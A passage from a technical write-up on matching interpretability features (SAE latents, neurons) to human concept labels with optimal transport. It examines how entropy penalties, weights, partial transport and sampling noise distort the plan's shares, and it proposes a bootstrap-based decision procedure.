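We can replace feature 1 with an open-water latent whose transport cost is 0.99 for both concepts. Feature 2 has a slightly lower cost for "spotted" than for "striped", so the water latent has to supply more of the mass for "striped". It sends 64% of its mass there at ε = 0.1, and 100% without the entropy penalty. Lowering ε therefore makes this meaningless match look more certain.

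The simplest remedy is to report each row's matched cost, Σⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ/aᵢ, beside its shares. This cost is 0.36 for feature 1, 0.56 after the increase of 0.2, and 0.99 for the water latent. The row's lowest cost is also worth reporting. If both costs are high, no concept fits the feature. If only the matched cost is high, a concept does fit the feature, but the weights or the penalty have moved mass away from that concept.

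### Splits that come from the weights alone

Weights can also split a feature that has a clear favourite. Take three features with a weight of 1/3 each and two concepts with a weight of 1/2 each. The table shows the costs and the cheapest plan, with no entropy penalty:

| Feature | Cost for concept 1 | Cost for concept 2 | Mass to concept 1 | Mass to concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
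| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Feature 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Feature 2 fits concept 1 far better than concept 2, yet its mass splits equally between them. Features 1 and 2 have a combined mass of 2/3, but concept 1 can hold only 1/2, so some of their mass must go to concept 2. The transport cost is lower if that mass comes from feature 2 rather than feature 1.

The split hardly depends on which concept fits feature 2 best. The lowest-cost plan would be the same if feature 2's cost for concept 2 were anywhere from 0 to just below 0.9, even though a cost of 0 would make concept 2 its best fit. A small entropy penalty doesn't help much, since the shares are 52% and 48% at ε = 0.1. Feature 2's matched cost of 0.3, against a lowest cost of 0.1, does give some warning.

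There are four main ways to loosen the weights, and each introduces a new choice:

| Method | What it allows | New choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced transport | Row and column sums can miss the weights at a price | The price ρ |
| One-sided constraints | Only the rows or only the columns must match their weights | Which side to fix |
| Partial transport | Some mass stays unmatched | The matched fraction s |
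| A "none" concept | Features can go to an extra column | Its cost or its weight |

### Paying to miss the weights

Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed sums with penalties. Let rᵢ and cⱼ be the row and column sums of the plan. The problem is to minimise

Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ + ρ KL(r|a) + ρ KL(c|b) + ε KL(P|ab).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(x|y) = Σ (x log(x/y) − x + y), which is zero only when the two sets of masses are equal. The last term compares P with the independent plan aᵢbⱼ. If the row and column sums of P were fixed, this term would differ from −εH(P) only by a constant. Here the total mass can change, so the two terms can lead to different plans.

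Setting the derivative with respect to Pᵢⱼ to zero gives

Cᵢⱼ + ρ log(rᵢ/aᵢ) + ρ log(cⱼ/bⱼ) + ε log(Pᵢⱼ/(aᵢbⱼ)) = 0.

The plan therefore has the familiar form uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ, now with Kᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) and uᵢ = (aᵢ/rᵢ)^(ρ/ε). Substituting rᵢ = uᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ and solving for uᵢ gives the new row update:

uᵢ = (aᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ)^(ρ/(ρ + ε)).

The column update has the same exponent, ρ/(ρ + ε). When ρ is very large, the exponent is close to 1 and the updates are nearly those of ordinary Sinkhorn. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 it is 0.83, so each pass makes only part of the usual correction. Peyré proves that each pass multiplies the largest error in the logarithms of the factors by at most ρ/(ρ + ε).

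A row's total mass now depends on how well the feature fits. If the column factors stay fixed, adding k to all of a feature's costs multiplies its mass by exp(−k/(ρ + ε)). If two features have the same preferences and weights but one has costs 0.6 higher for every concept, that feature gets 37% as much mass as the other when ρ = 0.5, and 5% as much when ρ = 0.1.

A low ρ also removes mass from good matches. With one feature, one concept, weights of 1 and no entropy penalty, the matched mass is exp(−C/(2ρ)). At ρ = 0.1, a pair with a cost of 0.9 keeps 1% of its mass, and a pair with a cost of 0.1 keeps only 61%. At ρ = 0.5, they keep 41% and 90%. We also can't read rᵢ/aᵢ as the fraction of a feature that was matched, because a row sum can exceed the feature's weight when a concept would otherwise receive less mass than its own weight.

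A total variation penalty gives a sharper cutoff. It adds ρ|rᵢ − aᵢ| to the objective for each row, and likewise for each column. Chizat, Peyré and colleagues (2016) derive updates for this and several other penalties in *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Optimal Transport Problems*. With total variation, the row factor is the usual aᵢ/Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ, limited to the range from exp(−ρ/ε) to exp(ρ/ε).

Without the entropy penalty, the best plan under total variation never uses a pair whose cost Cᵢⱼ exceeds 2ρ, because removing a unit of mass from a pair saves Cᵢⱼ and adds at most 2ρ in penalties. A researcher who wants to exclude pairs that cost more than 0.8 can therefore set ρ to 0.4. *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) proves a similar rule for one-to-one matching between graphs, with a separate penalty for each node.

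Neither penalty rules out forced splits. Peyré proves that an unbalanced plan is also the best balanced plan for its own row and column sums. Mass can still go to a second-choice concept if leaving it unmatched would increase the objective more.

### Fixing only one side

We often have some reason for the feature weights, such as how often each feature is active, but little idea how much mass a concept should receive. One option is to keep the rows exact and apply the penalty only to the columns. Ordinary Sinkhorn then updates the rows, and the exponent ρ/(ρ + ε) appears only in the column step. In the three-by-two example with ε = 0.1, feature 2 sends these shares to concept 1:

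| Price ρ of missing the concept weights | Share to concept 1 |
|---|---|
| No deviation allowed | 52% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0 | 98% |

Setting ρ = 0 removes the forced split, but each row is then proportional to bⱼ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) and no feature affects any other, so this is no longer a transport problem. The result is a good baseline for any plan, because a split that appears in the plan but not in the baseline came from competition for the concepts' mass.

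Exact row constraints still force every feature to match some concept. Adding a constant to every cost in a row doesn't change the transport plan, so the water latent, with costs of 0.99 and 0.99, splits its mass evenly between its two concepts. Fixing the columns and freeing the rows lets features drop out, but every concept must then receive its full mass, even if the network has no feature for it.

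Chizat and colleagues used a one-sided version to transfer colours between two very different photographs, keeping the first picture's colour distribution exact and relaxing the second's. The result depended strongly on the penalty. They set its parameters arbitrarily and note that no quantitative measure of quality exists for such pictures. The settings for matching features to concepts need a better justification, because a wrong match is harder to spot than an odd colour.

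### Matching only part of the mass

Partial transport fixes the amount of matched mass in advance. The plan must satisfy

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ aᵢ, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ and Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = s,

where s is between 0 and 1. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) treats this separately from one-sided partial transport and from the version that charges a price for unmatched mass.

*Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Chapel, Alaya and Gasso, 2020) turns the partial problem into a balanced one by adding a dummy row and a dummy column. Each has a weight of 1 − s when both sides have a total mass of 1. The cost of sending mass between a real item and a dummy is ξ, and the cost of sending it from dummy to dummy is more than 2ξ plus the largest real cost. This higher cost keeps the dummies from matching each other, so exactly s of the mass goes between real items. Deleting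 the dummy row and column leaves the partial plan.

The plan depends on s but not on ξ. Using the dummies adds 2(1 − s)ξ to the objective for every allowed plan that avoids the dummy-to-dummy cell, so changing ξ only shifts the total.

With an entropy penalty, Chizat and colleagues add a single factor z for the total mass, so that Pᵢⱼ = zuᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ. The algorithm repeats three updates:

1. uᵢ = min(1, aᵢ / (z Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ))
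2. vⱼ = min(1, bⱼ / (z Σᵢ Kᵢⱼuᵢ))
3. z = s / Σᵢⱼ uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ

Entropic optimal transport puts a little mass in every cell of the transport plan, so no feature is left completely unmatched. Exact optimal transport can leave whole rows empty, which makes unmatched features easier to identify.

Chapel and colleagues wanted to find the positive examples in an unlabelled mixture, given a separate set of known positives. They used outside information to set s to the share of positives in the mixture. They also added a term that encourages each unlabelled example to match completely or not at all. No comparable figure exists for the share of a network's features that a human vocabulary covers.

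Even a sensible s can leave good features partly unmatched. With s = 5/6 in the three-by-two example, the minimum-cost plans use only pairs with cost 0.1. Feature 2 no longer sends any mass to concept 2, but features 1 and 2 still have to share concept 1's capacity of 1/2. The most evenly spread of these plans leaves each of the two with a quarter of its mass unmatched, although both fit concept 1 well. Mass can therefore go unmatched simply because the right concept has no capacity left. This would be common when an SAE divides one concept among many latents.

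### Adding a "none" concept

A dummy column labelled "none", which seems the most direct solution, receives a share of the mass set by its fixed weight. A weight of 0.2 sends exactly 20% of the mass to "none", even if every feature has a good match. If the column's cost is the same for every feature, that cost has no effect, because adding a constant to a column doesn't change a balanced plan.

For the cost to act as a cutoff, the column's total must be free. Suppose the real columns are free too and "none" costs τ. A feature then sends it the share

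exp(−τ/ε) / (exp(−τ/ε) + Σⱼ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε)).

With a long vocabulary, the many poor matches can together get more mass than the dummy. For example, suppose a feature has a cost of 0.95 for each of 312 bird attributes, the dummy's cost τ is 0.8, and ε is 0.1. The dummy gets only 1.4% of the feature's mass, even though its cost is the lowest, and the attributes share the rest. To get more than half, its cost would have to be lower than theirs by more than ε log 312, or about 0.57. Counting the dummy as 312 columns, which is the same as lowering its cost by ε log 312, raises its share to 82%.

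A "none" column whose total weight is not fixed seems the best choice for describing features, because its cutoff, τ, is on the same scale as the matching costs. A researcher can look at pairs with costs near τ and decide whether they should count as matches. The constraints on the concept weights can then be loose or absent. If they stay strict, a feature may still go to "none" because the concept it matches has already received its full weight.

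### Partial matching between networks and brains

The best experimental evidence for leaving units unmatched comes from comparing neurons with other neurons. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla add a matched fraction s to soft matching, which otherwise forces every neuron to match. They use cosine distance as the transport cost.

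They choose s with an L-curve. The program computes the best plan for a series of evenly spaced values of s and plots the transport cost against the unmatched fraction 1 − s. It then picks the point where the curve bends most sharply, which is the largest value of

cost(next) − 2 × cost(current) + cost(previous).

In the first simulation, one network had 120 units and the other had 190. The first 100 units of each formed true pairs, and the rest were random noise. The L-curve gave s = 90/190, or about 0.47, and the plan left out the noise units. The true pairs could have carried slightly more mass, up to 100/190, because each unit in the larger network has mass 1/190. Each unit in the smaller network has mass 1/120, so even a perfect pair leaves 37% of that unit's mass unmatched.

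The second simulation asked which of two candidate models was closer to a reference network of 100 units. Model A contained all 100 reference units plus 60 noise units. Model B had 100 units, 80 of which matched the reference. These are the correlation scores, where higher means more similar:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |
| Forced matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |

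Kapoor and colleagues say model A should rank first because it shares more units with the reference, but only partial matching ranks it there. The weights explain most of the error in forced matching. Model A's 60 noise units hold 37.5% of its mass, so at most 62.5% can go to true pairs, compared with 80% for model B. Forced matching penalises a model for having extra units, so it would also penalise a feature set with thousands of unlisted features.

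They then matched brain scans of two people who had viewed the same images. As s fell, the remaining voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures) responded more consistently when the same image appeared again. The method did not use this consistency, so the increase is independent evidence that the right voxels dropped out. The matching score also rose over the same range, but this is weaker evidence because removing the worst matches normally raises the score.

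Another test pooled voxels from two visual areas and measured how often a voxel matched one from the corresponding area in the other person. Partial matching was more precise than forced matching for all 15 pairs of areas, but in ten of them the gain was 0.01 or less. The largest gain, from 0.833 to 0.971, came from keeping only 42% of the voxels. Kapoor and colleagues also tried removing voxels whose consistency was below 0.3. In their results table, this filter beat partial matching in eight of the 15 pairs and tied in one. When matching features to concepts, a plain filter is therefore also worth trying, such as dropping every feature whose lowest cost is too high.

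The last experiments compared two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained from different random starting weights. Kapoor and colleagues removed the units that partial matching ranked lowest. The remaining units aligned almost as well as those left by a far slower method, which removes one unit at a time and recomputes the match after each removal. Ranking units by their correlations under a forced plan did much worse.

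They also generated the image that most strongly activated each unit. Well-matched pairs had nearly identical images and poorly matched pairs had different ones, although the paper shows only examples and does not count them. Rotating one network's activations lowered the alignment at every s they tested, so the best-matched units seem to correspond individually, not just as a group.

### Would the L-curve work for a list of concepts?

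Kapoor and colleagues say it is unclear how widely the L-curve applies. The slope of the cost curve is the added cost of matching a little more mass, and the method looks for the largest jump in that slope. In the simulations, the cost was low for true pairs and high for noise, which produced a clear jump.

Feature–concept costs are more likely to rise gradually, because overlapping labels create many middling matches and a narrow latent can have a high F1 cost even if it never activates outside its concept. If the cost rises smoothly, the sharpest bend may come from noise or from the spacing between values of s, and it often falls near one end of the range. In the brain data, the L-curve method kept at least 95% of the voxels in 11 of the 15 pairs, so it may not have found a meaningful bend.

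A clear bend can also come from the weights. In the three-by-two example, each extra unit of matched mass adds 0.1 to the cost until s reaches 5/6, where concept 1 is full, and 0.5 after that. Choosing s at the bend of the L-curve would give 5/6 and leave some mass unmatched, although every feature fits one of the concepts at a cost of 0.1.

A researcher could test any of these settings by deleting concepts from the list. For example, they could find latents that clearly match "red wing", remove that column and any near-synonyms, and recompute the plan. A good value of s, ρ or τ would leave those latents unmatched without dropping latents whose concepts are still in the list. Repeating this for many concepts would give an error rate for each setting, which choosing a value from the bend in a curve does not.

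## Why is a feature's mass spread over several concepts?

A feature that does fit something in the list can still have its mass spread over several concepts. This may mean that the feature fits them about equally well, but there are other possible causes:

| Cause | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tie or near-tie | The feature fits two or more concepts about equally well | Compare the costs in the feature's own row |
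| Weights | The best concept has no room for all of the feature's mass | Remove the concept weights |
| Entropy penalty | Spreading the mass lowers the penalised total | Lower ε, or change the penalty |
| Noise | Errors in the costs make a poor match look like a close rival | Resample the inputs |

The match between a feature and the concepts is ambiguous only when the feature fits several concepts equally well, and this can happen for two reasons. A feature that fits "white belly" and "white underparts" equally well may have just one meaning, because the two labels nearly always occur together. One that fits "striped breast" and "red wing" equally well is more likely to be polysemantic. Images that have only one of the two labels can help tell these cases apart. If the feature is active on images with only the first label and also on images with only the second, it probably covers both concepts.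 If there are hardly any such images, the dataset can't separate the labels.

### Lowering the penalty

Spread that comes from the penalty disappears as ε falls, while spread that comes from exact ties or the weights remains. The table follows three split rows from earlier examples and gives the share of its mass that each feature sends to its second concept:

| Cause of the split | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
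|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (feature 1, with "striped" and "spotted") | 36% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Weights (feature 2, with three features and two concepts) | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Tie (the stripes feature, next to the underside feature) | 38% | 43% | 43% |

At ε = 0.5 the three rows look much the same, so a single plan with a large penalty says little about the cause.

How fast the odds change as ε shrinks also helps explain why a feature's mass is split. In the two-by-two case, the odds p/(1 − p) equal exp(D/(2ε)), so halving ε squares them. Feature 1's odds rise from 16 to 1 at ε = 0.1 to 259 to 1 at ε = 0.05. Larger tables behave roughly the same way once ε is small. If the odds settle at a constant instead, the split comes from a tie or the weights.

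Near-ties complicate this test. Estimated costs are almost never exactly equal, so a small enough ε removes nearly every tie that the weights don't force. With equal weights and D = 0.01, a feature sends 52% of its mass to its first concept at ε = 0.05 and 99% at ε = 0.001. It makes sense to stop lowering ε once it is about as small as the errors in the costs, because below that point sampling errors start to produce sharp matches.

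### How small does ε have to be?

Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, proved a bound on how far the penalty can move a plan. The bound depends on two numbers:

- **The gap** is the difference in cost between the cheapest vertex and the next-cheapest one. A vertex is an allowed plan that is not a blend of two others, which in transport means a plan without loops. Vertices that tie for the lowest cost all count as cheapest.
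- **R** is the range of entropy, meaning the largest entropy of any allowed plan minus the smallest. With n equal weights on each side, the independent plan has entropy 2 ln n and a one-to-one plan has entropy ln n, so R = ln n.

For plans with a total mass of 1, once ε is at most gap/(1 + R),

distance from the entropic plan to the cheapest plans ≤ 2 exp(1 + R − gap/ε).

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Half of this distance is the fraction of the mass in the wrong place.

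The proof is short. Every plan is a blend of vertices, so the entropic plan is a blend of a cheapest plan, with weight 1 − γ, and a plan made from more expensive vertices, with weight γ. Its cost is therefore above the minimum by at least gap × γ. Since it minimises the entropic problem, this extra cost can be at most ε times the entropy it gains over the cheapest plan. Blending can add at most h(γ) + Rγ to the entropy, where h(γ) = −γ ln γ − (1 − γ) ln(1 − γ). Together these facts give

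gap × γ ≤ ε (h(γ) + Rγ).

Because h(γ)/γ is at most 1 − ln γ, dividing by εγ and rearranging gives γ ≤ exp(1 + R − gap/ε). The distance is at most 2γ.

In the striped and spotted example, the gap is D/2 ≈ 0.28 and R = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.042 and the true distance is 0.008. The bound is much looser for large tables, as in an example with a long vocabulary.

### Long vocabularies dilute good matches

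Suppose there are m features and m concepts, all with equal weights. Each feature has one right concept, which costs 0, and every other concept costs 0.3. All the rows then have the same pattern, and the right concept receives the share

1 / (1 + (m − 1) exp(−0.3/ε)).

Weed used a single row of this kind to show that no general improvement of the bound is possible, apart from constant factors. The formula also shows how strongly the shares depend on the length of the vocabulary:

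| Concepts | Share of the right concept at ε = 0.05 | ε at which its share is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 4% | 0.025 |

None of these features is ambiguous. At ε = 0.05, the right concept always receives about 400 times as much mass as any other concept, but with 10,000 concepts the others together receive 96%. With the 312 bird attributes, the right concept would receive 56%. The ratio of the two largest shares in a row avoids this problem because here it doesn't depend on the number of concepts.

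The required ε falls slowly as the vocabulary grows, although Weed's bound suggests that it falls quickly. With 1,000 features and 1,000 concepts, the second-best vertex swaps the partners of two features. Each feature carries a thousandth of the mass, so the gap between the best and second-best vertices is 2 × 0.3/1,000 = 0.0006. Weed's bound then requires an ε of about 0.00005 to guarantee that at most 1% of the mass is in the wrong place. By the exact formula, an ε more than 500 times larger, 0.026, is small enough.

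The bound is so conservative because the proof uses only the cost of the smallest possible mistake. It therefore does not rule out a plan that is entirely wrong but has a cost only 0.0006 above the minimum. In this example, moving all the mass to wrong concepts would raise the cost by 0.3.

Some cost tables, however, need a very small ε before the soft plan comes close to the cheapest one. Weed describes a table in which each feature fits its own concept and the next one perfectly, except the last feature, which fits only its own. All other pairs cost 1. The only cheapest plan matches every feature to its own concept. With 100 features, Weed's argument implies that at least one feature puts 10% or more of its mass on other concepts whenever ε is above about 0.0046. But 99 of these features fit two concepts equally well, so the soft plan describes them better than the cheapest plan does.

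The theorem explains why lowering ε works as a test, but it is little help in choosing a value. The gap is hard to compute, and a single vertex whose transport cost is just above the minimum can make it tiny. Weed's second version ignores such vertices, but it bounds only the plan's transport cost, so the plan's entries may still be far from those of the optimal plan. Weed also left open why Cuturi had found good accuracy on real data with fairly large penalties.

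Debiasing, a popular correction, does not solve the problem either. It subtracts the results of matching each set with itself, which would require costs between pairs of features and between pairs of concepts. It also corrects total costs or transport maps (which send each point to a single destination), not the entries of a plan. Even for maps, Pooladian, Cuturi and Niles-Weed (2022) proved in *Debiaser Beware* that debiasing can make an estimate arbitrarily worse, however small ε is.

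### Removing the concept weights

If a split remains at small ε, the feature's own costs show whether it comes from a tie or from the weights. Take these costs, with equal weights on both sides:

| Feature | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Feature B | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For both features, the transport cost to concept 1 is 0.2 lower than to concept 2, so neither feature is ambiguous in its own row of the cost matrix. However, concept 1 can hold only half the total mass. The two one-to-one plans have the same total cost (D = 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0), so both features split their mass evenly at every ε.

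We can test for this with the baseline from the previous section, which has no concept constraints. With equal weights, a feature's shares are proportional to exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), which is a softmax.

At ε = 0.1, both features then send 88% of their mass to concept 1. If the costs in a row were equal, the softmax would still split the mass evenly.

### Ambiguity that the plan hides

The same comparison can reveal ambiguity in a row that looks sharp. These are the costs from the striped and spotted example, with the share that each feature sends to its main concept at ε = 0.1:

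| Feature | Cost for "striped" | Cost for "spotted" | Share in the plan | Share in the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.333 | 0.778 | 94% | 99% |
| Feature 2 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 94% | 75% |

Feature 2's softmax puts a quarter of its mass on "striped", which reflects its costs better than the plan's 6%. With two features, two concepts and equal weights, the plan's log-odds for each feature's preferred concept are the average of the two features' softmax log-odds. These are 4.44 for feature 1 and 1.11 for feature 2, and their average of 2.78 puts 94% of each feature's mass on its preferred concept. Feature 1 strongly prefers "striped" and supplies most of the mass that concept can receive, so feature 2 can send little there.

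The stripes feature in the first bird table is a more extreme case. Alongside the belly feature, it sent 92% of its mass to "striped breast" at ε = 0.1, but the softmax gives 50%. A sharp row can therefore be an artefact of the weights, just as a split row can, and checking only the split rows misses features like this one.

The softmax still depends on ε and on the size of the vocabulary. At ε = 0.05, feature 2's share for "spotted" rises from 75% to 90%. The comparison shows whether features are competing for a concept's mass, but it can't be used to decide whether a cost difference of 0.11 is small enough to call a near-tie.

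### Using a different penalty

Another way to test the penalty is to replace it. Blondel, Seguy and Rolet (2017), in *Smooth and Sparse Optimal Transport*, point out that filling every cell can be a problem when the plan itself is of interest. One of their alternatives is the penalty on squared entries mentioned earlier. The problem is to minimise

Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼPᵢⱼ + (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ²,

with the usual row and column sums. In the two-by-two case with equal weights, this is −Dp/2 + (λ/4)(p² + (1 − p)²) plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for D of at least 0,

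p = min(1, 1/2 + D/(2λ)).

With D = 0.556, the main concept gets 64% at λ = 2, 78% at λ = 1 and 100% when λ is 0.556 or less. At those values, the other cells are exactly zero, which can't happen with the entropy penalty.

Changing the penalty does not reveal hidden ambiguity, though, because the weights still force both features to have the same p. Feature 2 therefore also gets exactly zero for "striped".

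González-Sanz and Nutz (2024), in *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs*, give an exact formula for the threshold in larger problems. Below this threshold, the quadratic plan exactly minimizes the transport cost. They scale the penalty by the product of the weights. Converted to λ, their formula gives a threshold of 0.3m for the example with m concepts and costs of 0 and 0.3. Like ε, λ therefore can't simply be carried over from one vocabulary to another.

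In general, the threshold depends on the optimal plan without the penalty, so we can't find the threshold without first solving the unpenalized problem. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (2025) explains this and gives computable bounds for average cases. *Geometry and Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Optimal Transport I* (2026) studies how quickly plans with a quadratic penalty approach the unpenalized optimal plan for continuous distributions, where mass can spread over a region instead of a list of cells.

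#### When a zero is misleading

An exact zero looks like strong evidence that a feature doesn't match a concept. But González-Sanz, Nutz and Riveros Valdevenito (2024), in *Monotonicity in Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs*, built an example with five features and five concepts in which the quadratic plan puts a zero on the best match. After adding a constant to make the costs non-negative, they are:

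| Feature | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Feature 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Feature 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Feature 5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The plan with the lowest transport cost matches each feature to the concept with the same number. At an intermediate penalty strength, however, the plan assigns a quarter of feature 1's mass to each of concepts 2 to 5 and none to concept 1. Someone who saw only this plan would wrongly conclude that feature 1 represents all four of those concepts and not concept 1.

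Such cases are probably rare. González-Sanz and colleagues proved that with equal weights they can't occur when each side has at most four items, and they found none in experiments with larger random cost tables. More usefully, they also proved that for a single row without concept weights, a concept that drops out as the penalty falls never comes back. This single-row problem gives a sparse counterpart to the softmax, with a penalty of (τ/2) times the sum of the squared shares. At τ = 0.3, feature 1 sends all its mass to "striped", while feature 2 sends 69% to "spotted" and 31% to "striped".

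#### What the size of a share means in a tie

The choice of penalty affects tied rows even when the penalty is very small. Among the many cheapest plans for the table with the underside feature, the quadratic plan becomes the one with the smallest sum of squares, not the most spread-out one that the entropic plan approaches. These are the shares that each feature sends to "striped breast" in the limit, with the rest going to "striped belly":

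| Feature | Entropy | Squared entries |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 57% | 55% |
| Underside | 57% | 62.5% |

Dividing each squared entry by the product of its row and column weights returns the quadratic shares to 57%. The exact proportions in a tied row therefore depend on the form of the penalty as well as the weights.

#### Limiting the number of matches

*Sparsity-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2022) directly limits the number of non-zero entries in each column to k. Transposing the table would apply this limit to the number of concepts per feature. Each feature would then have a short, readable list of matches, but the researcher has to choose k in advance. If k = 2, a feature with three meanings will lose one. The limit also makes the problem non-convex, so an algorithm may stop at a suboptimal plan.

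### Resampling the inputs

The costs come from a limited number of labelled inputs, so some near-ties will be due to chance. Feature 2's F1 scores for "spotted" and "striped" differ by only 0.11. If no image has both labels, the standard error of this difference is about 0.08, and "striped" would be the better match in roughly 9% of resampled datasets. For feature 1, the difference is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.07, so its best match would almost never change.

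A simple way to measure this is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets of the same size from the original inputs, with replacement. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* uses it to find a set of likely concepts for each neuron:

1. Draw 100 bootstrap datasets.
2. Find the best concept for the neuron in each one.
3. Rank the concepts by how often they came first.
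4. Add concepts to the set in that order until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 datasets.

For feature 1, the set would contain only "striped". Feature 2 would probably get both concepts, because "spotted" would come first in only about 91 datasets. The researchers also applied the method to neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Labels from NetDissect, which uses where in an image a neuron is active, were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect.

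The paper proves that the set contains the right concept with a certain probability, but the proof assumes that this concept beats every other by a positive margin, so the guarantee doesn't cover exact ties. The required sample grows with the number of concepts and shrinks as the margin widens. For IoU, feature 2's margin is 0.10. With 312 concepts, the paper's formula requires about 1,900 images that have the feature, the label or both to keep the chance of a wrong winner in one dataset below 5%. Feature 2 has only 130 to 140 such images for each label. The 1,900 figure is a worst case, but it suggests that the right concept will be hard to identify for many rows when the vocabulary is long.

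Rare concepts are especially difficult to estimate matches for. In the paper's simulation of a concept that applied to one input in a thousand, estimates of recall (the share of a concept's inputs on which the neuron is active) had much larger errors than those of precision or IoU.

#### Sampling error in the plan itself

We can also resample the whole plan. Klatt, Tameling and Munk (2018), in *Empirical Regularized Optimal Transport*, proved that when the weights come from a random sample, the errors in the entropic plan shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and their distribution approaches a normal one. They also proved that the bootstrap estimates these errors correctly in large samples. *Central limit theorems for entropy-regularized optimal transport on finite spaces* (2017) studies the total transport cost in a similar way.

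Both results depend on the entropy penalty. Without a penalty, a tiny change in the weights can change which cells are empty, and the ordinary bootstrap fails for the transport distance. The proof for plans also doesn't cover the quadratic penalty, because it requires every entry of the plan to be positive.

The theorem assumes the costs are known, so it suits weights based on how often features and labels occur but doesn't account for errors in the F1 scores. *Empirical Optimal Transport under Estimated Costs* (Hundrieser, Mordant and colleagues, 2023) allows for estimated costs, but its results concern the total cost without a penalty, not the entries of the plan. For a fixed ε, the entropic plan also changes smoothly with the costs, so the argument by Klatt and colleagues should extend to estimated costs.

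Small penalties make the plan more sensitive to errors. Suppose that two features and two concepts have equal weights and a true D of 0, but sampling error makes it 0.05. The true share is 50% at either penalty, but the estimated share is 56% at ε = 0.1 and 92% at ε = 0.01. Simulations by Klatt and colleagues are consistent with this, although they measured the transport distance and not the plan. The normal approximation was already good with 25 samples when ε was twice the median cost, but it needed 5,000 when ε was a fifth of the median. Cuturi's best rule for digits sets ε even lower, at the median divided by 9.

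A stable plan doesn't guarantee a stable match. If feature 2's cost difference changes by one standard error, its share in the plan at ε = 0.1 moves only from 94% to 91% or 96%, mostly because feature 1's cost difference is large. It is therefore important to resample the costs in each row as well as the plan.

More data can separate noise from a real tie. If two concepts fit a feature equally well, each will keep coming first in about half of the resampled datasets, however many inputs there are. If one fits better, it will come first more often as the dataset grows.

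### A decision procedure

These tests can be combined into a procedure for each feature:

1. **Set a margin.** Before looking at the plan, choose the smallest cost difference that matters, such as 0.05.
2. **Check that something fits.** If even the lowest cost in the row is too high, leave the feature unmatched.
3. **Compare the costs.** Use the bootstrap to find a 95% interval for the difference between the best concept's cost and each close rival's. If the whole interval is within the margin on either side of zero, the concepts tie and the feature is ambiguous, even if its row in the plan is sharp. If the whole interval is above the margin, the feature has a clear favourite. Otherwise the data can't settle the question.
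4. **Check the weights.** If there is a clear favourite but the plan splits the row, compute the softmax at the same ε. If the split largely disappears, it came from the weights.
5. **Check the penalty.** If the softmax is split too, lower ε or use the sparse version. The split should disappear, which means that the penalty was too strong for these costs or for a vocabulary of this length.

With a margin of 0.05, feature 1 clearly matches "striped" best, since the interval for its cost difference runs from about 0.31 to 0.58. Feature 2's interval runs from −0.05 to 0.27, so we can't tell from the data whether it has a near-tie or matches "spotted" clearly better. With nine times as many images in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 0.06 to 0.16, and "spotted" would clearly be the best match.

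## When can the entries be read as probabilities?

Dividing a row of the plan by its weight gives shares that sum to 1. These shares are probabilities only under a particular model of how features relate to concepts, with weights and a value of ε that fit that model. Without such a model, a share of 94% does not imply a 94% chance that the feature means that concept. In the striped and spotted example, the main share ranged from 64% to 99% depending on ε, while the evidence about the features stayed the same.

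### A model in which a row is a probability

Suppose each concept j has a prototype μⱼ, the list of activations that a perfect feature for it would have. Each feature xᵢ is a copy of one prototype with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to every entry, and a fraction bⱼ of the features copy concept j. Statisticians call this a mixture model. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that feature i copies concept j, given its activations, is

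bⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σₖ bₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²/(2σ²)).

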